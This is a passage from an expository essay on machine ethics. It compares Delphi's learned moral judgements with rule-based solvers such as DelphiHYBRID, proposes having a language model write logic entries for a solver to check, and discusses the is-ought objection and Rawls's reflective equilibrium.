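Delphi's judgements of the whole event and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, and all other judgements have a weight of 1. In an invented example, Delphi's judgement of an event is positive and the judgements from four rules are negative. Dropping Delphi's judgement loses 3 points and gains 4, so the solver drops it. If only two rules give negative judgements, keeping all three judgements and keeping only Delphi's both score 5. The vote is negative if the solver keeps all three and positive if it keeps only Delphi's,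 so the verdict depends on how the solver breaks the tie.

DelphiHYBRID's accuracy was 3.7% higher than Delphi's on a set of difficult, morally charged queries from the demo, but 2.0% lower on ordinary examples from the Norm Bank. If every error counted equally, the hybrid would be better overall only if more than about a third of queries were difficult. But approving of genocide is a worse error than misjudging a breach of etiquette, which favours the hybrid. The hybrid also lets users see which judgements conflicted and change a rule.

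The rules are much cruder than the tests for double effect. One of them treats a killing as probably neutral if the words about protecting life outweigh the words about killing. The program doesn't check whether the killing was necessary or what it contributed to the goal, so it could not use the structure of the two acts to distinguish switching the trolley from pushing the man. Delphi might rate the two acts differently, but it would not output an explanation.

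### Letting a solver check the plan

In a closer combination, the language model would write library entries and the solver would reason with them. For the hospital case, it could work like this:

1. The model reads the story and lists methods for getting the patient to hospital. It may add one that the programmer forgot, such as asking the owner to drive.
2. For each method, it writes an entry with conditions, effects and exceptions, and notes which step needs which effect.
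3. A program rejects entries that have the wrong format or contradict the story.
4. The solver derives the consequences, tests whether each harm is a means, and compares the outcomes.
5. The program prints the trace and marks every line that came from the model.

The user should ask the model for the entries without asking for a verdict, because a model that has already given a verdict may write entries that support it. Human programmers who have already reached a verdict may do the same.

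People would not have to check every entry, because the program could remove one proposed entry at a time, rerun the solver and see whether the verdict changes. In the example of the doctor on call, removing the rule that a stranded doctor cannot treat her patients changes the verdict, so somebody should confirm that rule. This method needs one extra run per entry. It can miss cases where two entries each support the same verdict, and it can't detect a side-effect that the language model never proposed.

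The translation into logic is the weakest point. Galatolo and colleagues observe that this approach requires every premise and conclusion to correspond unambiguously to a formula, which is hard in moral reasoning, especially when deriving precepts from values. For example, the verdict on the threat can depend on whether the model writes that the owner hands over his keys out of fear or because he expects violence. Both readings are reasonable, and the solver provides no basis for choosing between them.

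The program could ask for several translations and abstain if they lead to different verdicts. Agreement would be reassuring but not conclusive, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

### Learning what people think is right

A common objection to systems like Delphi is that they equate what people think is right with what is right. This is a version of the is-ought problem, since facts about what is the case do not by themselves establish what ought to be. If most people in a society approve of something cruel, a model that accurately predicts their approval will label it acceptable.

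Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes people's judgements and does not prescribe a moral truth. This fairly describes how they trained it, but Delphi's answers take the form "it's wrong" rather than "most of these crowdworkers would call it wrong". Jiang and colleagues also used Delphi to choose the more morally positive sentences for computer-written stories, where its predictions serve as a standard regardless of how it was trained.

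Their stronger reply is that hand-written rules also come from somebody's judgement. A researcher who works top-down has to decide which principles to consider, while a large collection of other people's judgements leaves less room for the researcher's own. In the libraries described earlier, for example, Reeves decided that a rabbit's health counts, and Berreby and colleagues decided to call a patient's death a killing. Even Olson's logic, which has no built-in moral rules, depends on someone choosing the facts.

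However, this shows only that both approaches have the problem. A million judgements are better evidence of what people think than one programmer's opinion, but they are not a million independent arguments that what people think is right. The Norm Bank's contributors were also mostly educated white Americans, and more judgements from the same group would not have corrected Delphi's answer about eating with the left hand.

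The data do not separate how the world is from how it ought to be. Delphi made far fewer errors on the human-rights statements when the wording included "should". Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model learned both the current state of the world and people's hopes for a better one. Someone who denies that homeless people have a certain right may be describing how the world treats them without approving of it.

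Jiang and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Rawls for a way to combine the two approaches. In 1951 Rawls proposed looking for patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. By 1971 he favoured a method called reflective equilibrium, in which people sometimes change a principle because it conflicts with a judgement they are sure of, and sometimes give up a common belief because it conflicts with justice. DelphiHYBRID combines judgements and principles, but when they conflict, the solver only sets some judgements aside for that case. It leaves Delphi and the ten principles unchanged, so a person still has to read the conflicts and decide which side to change.
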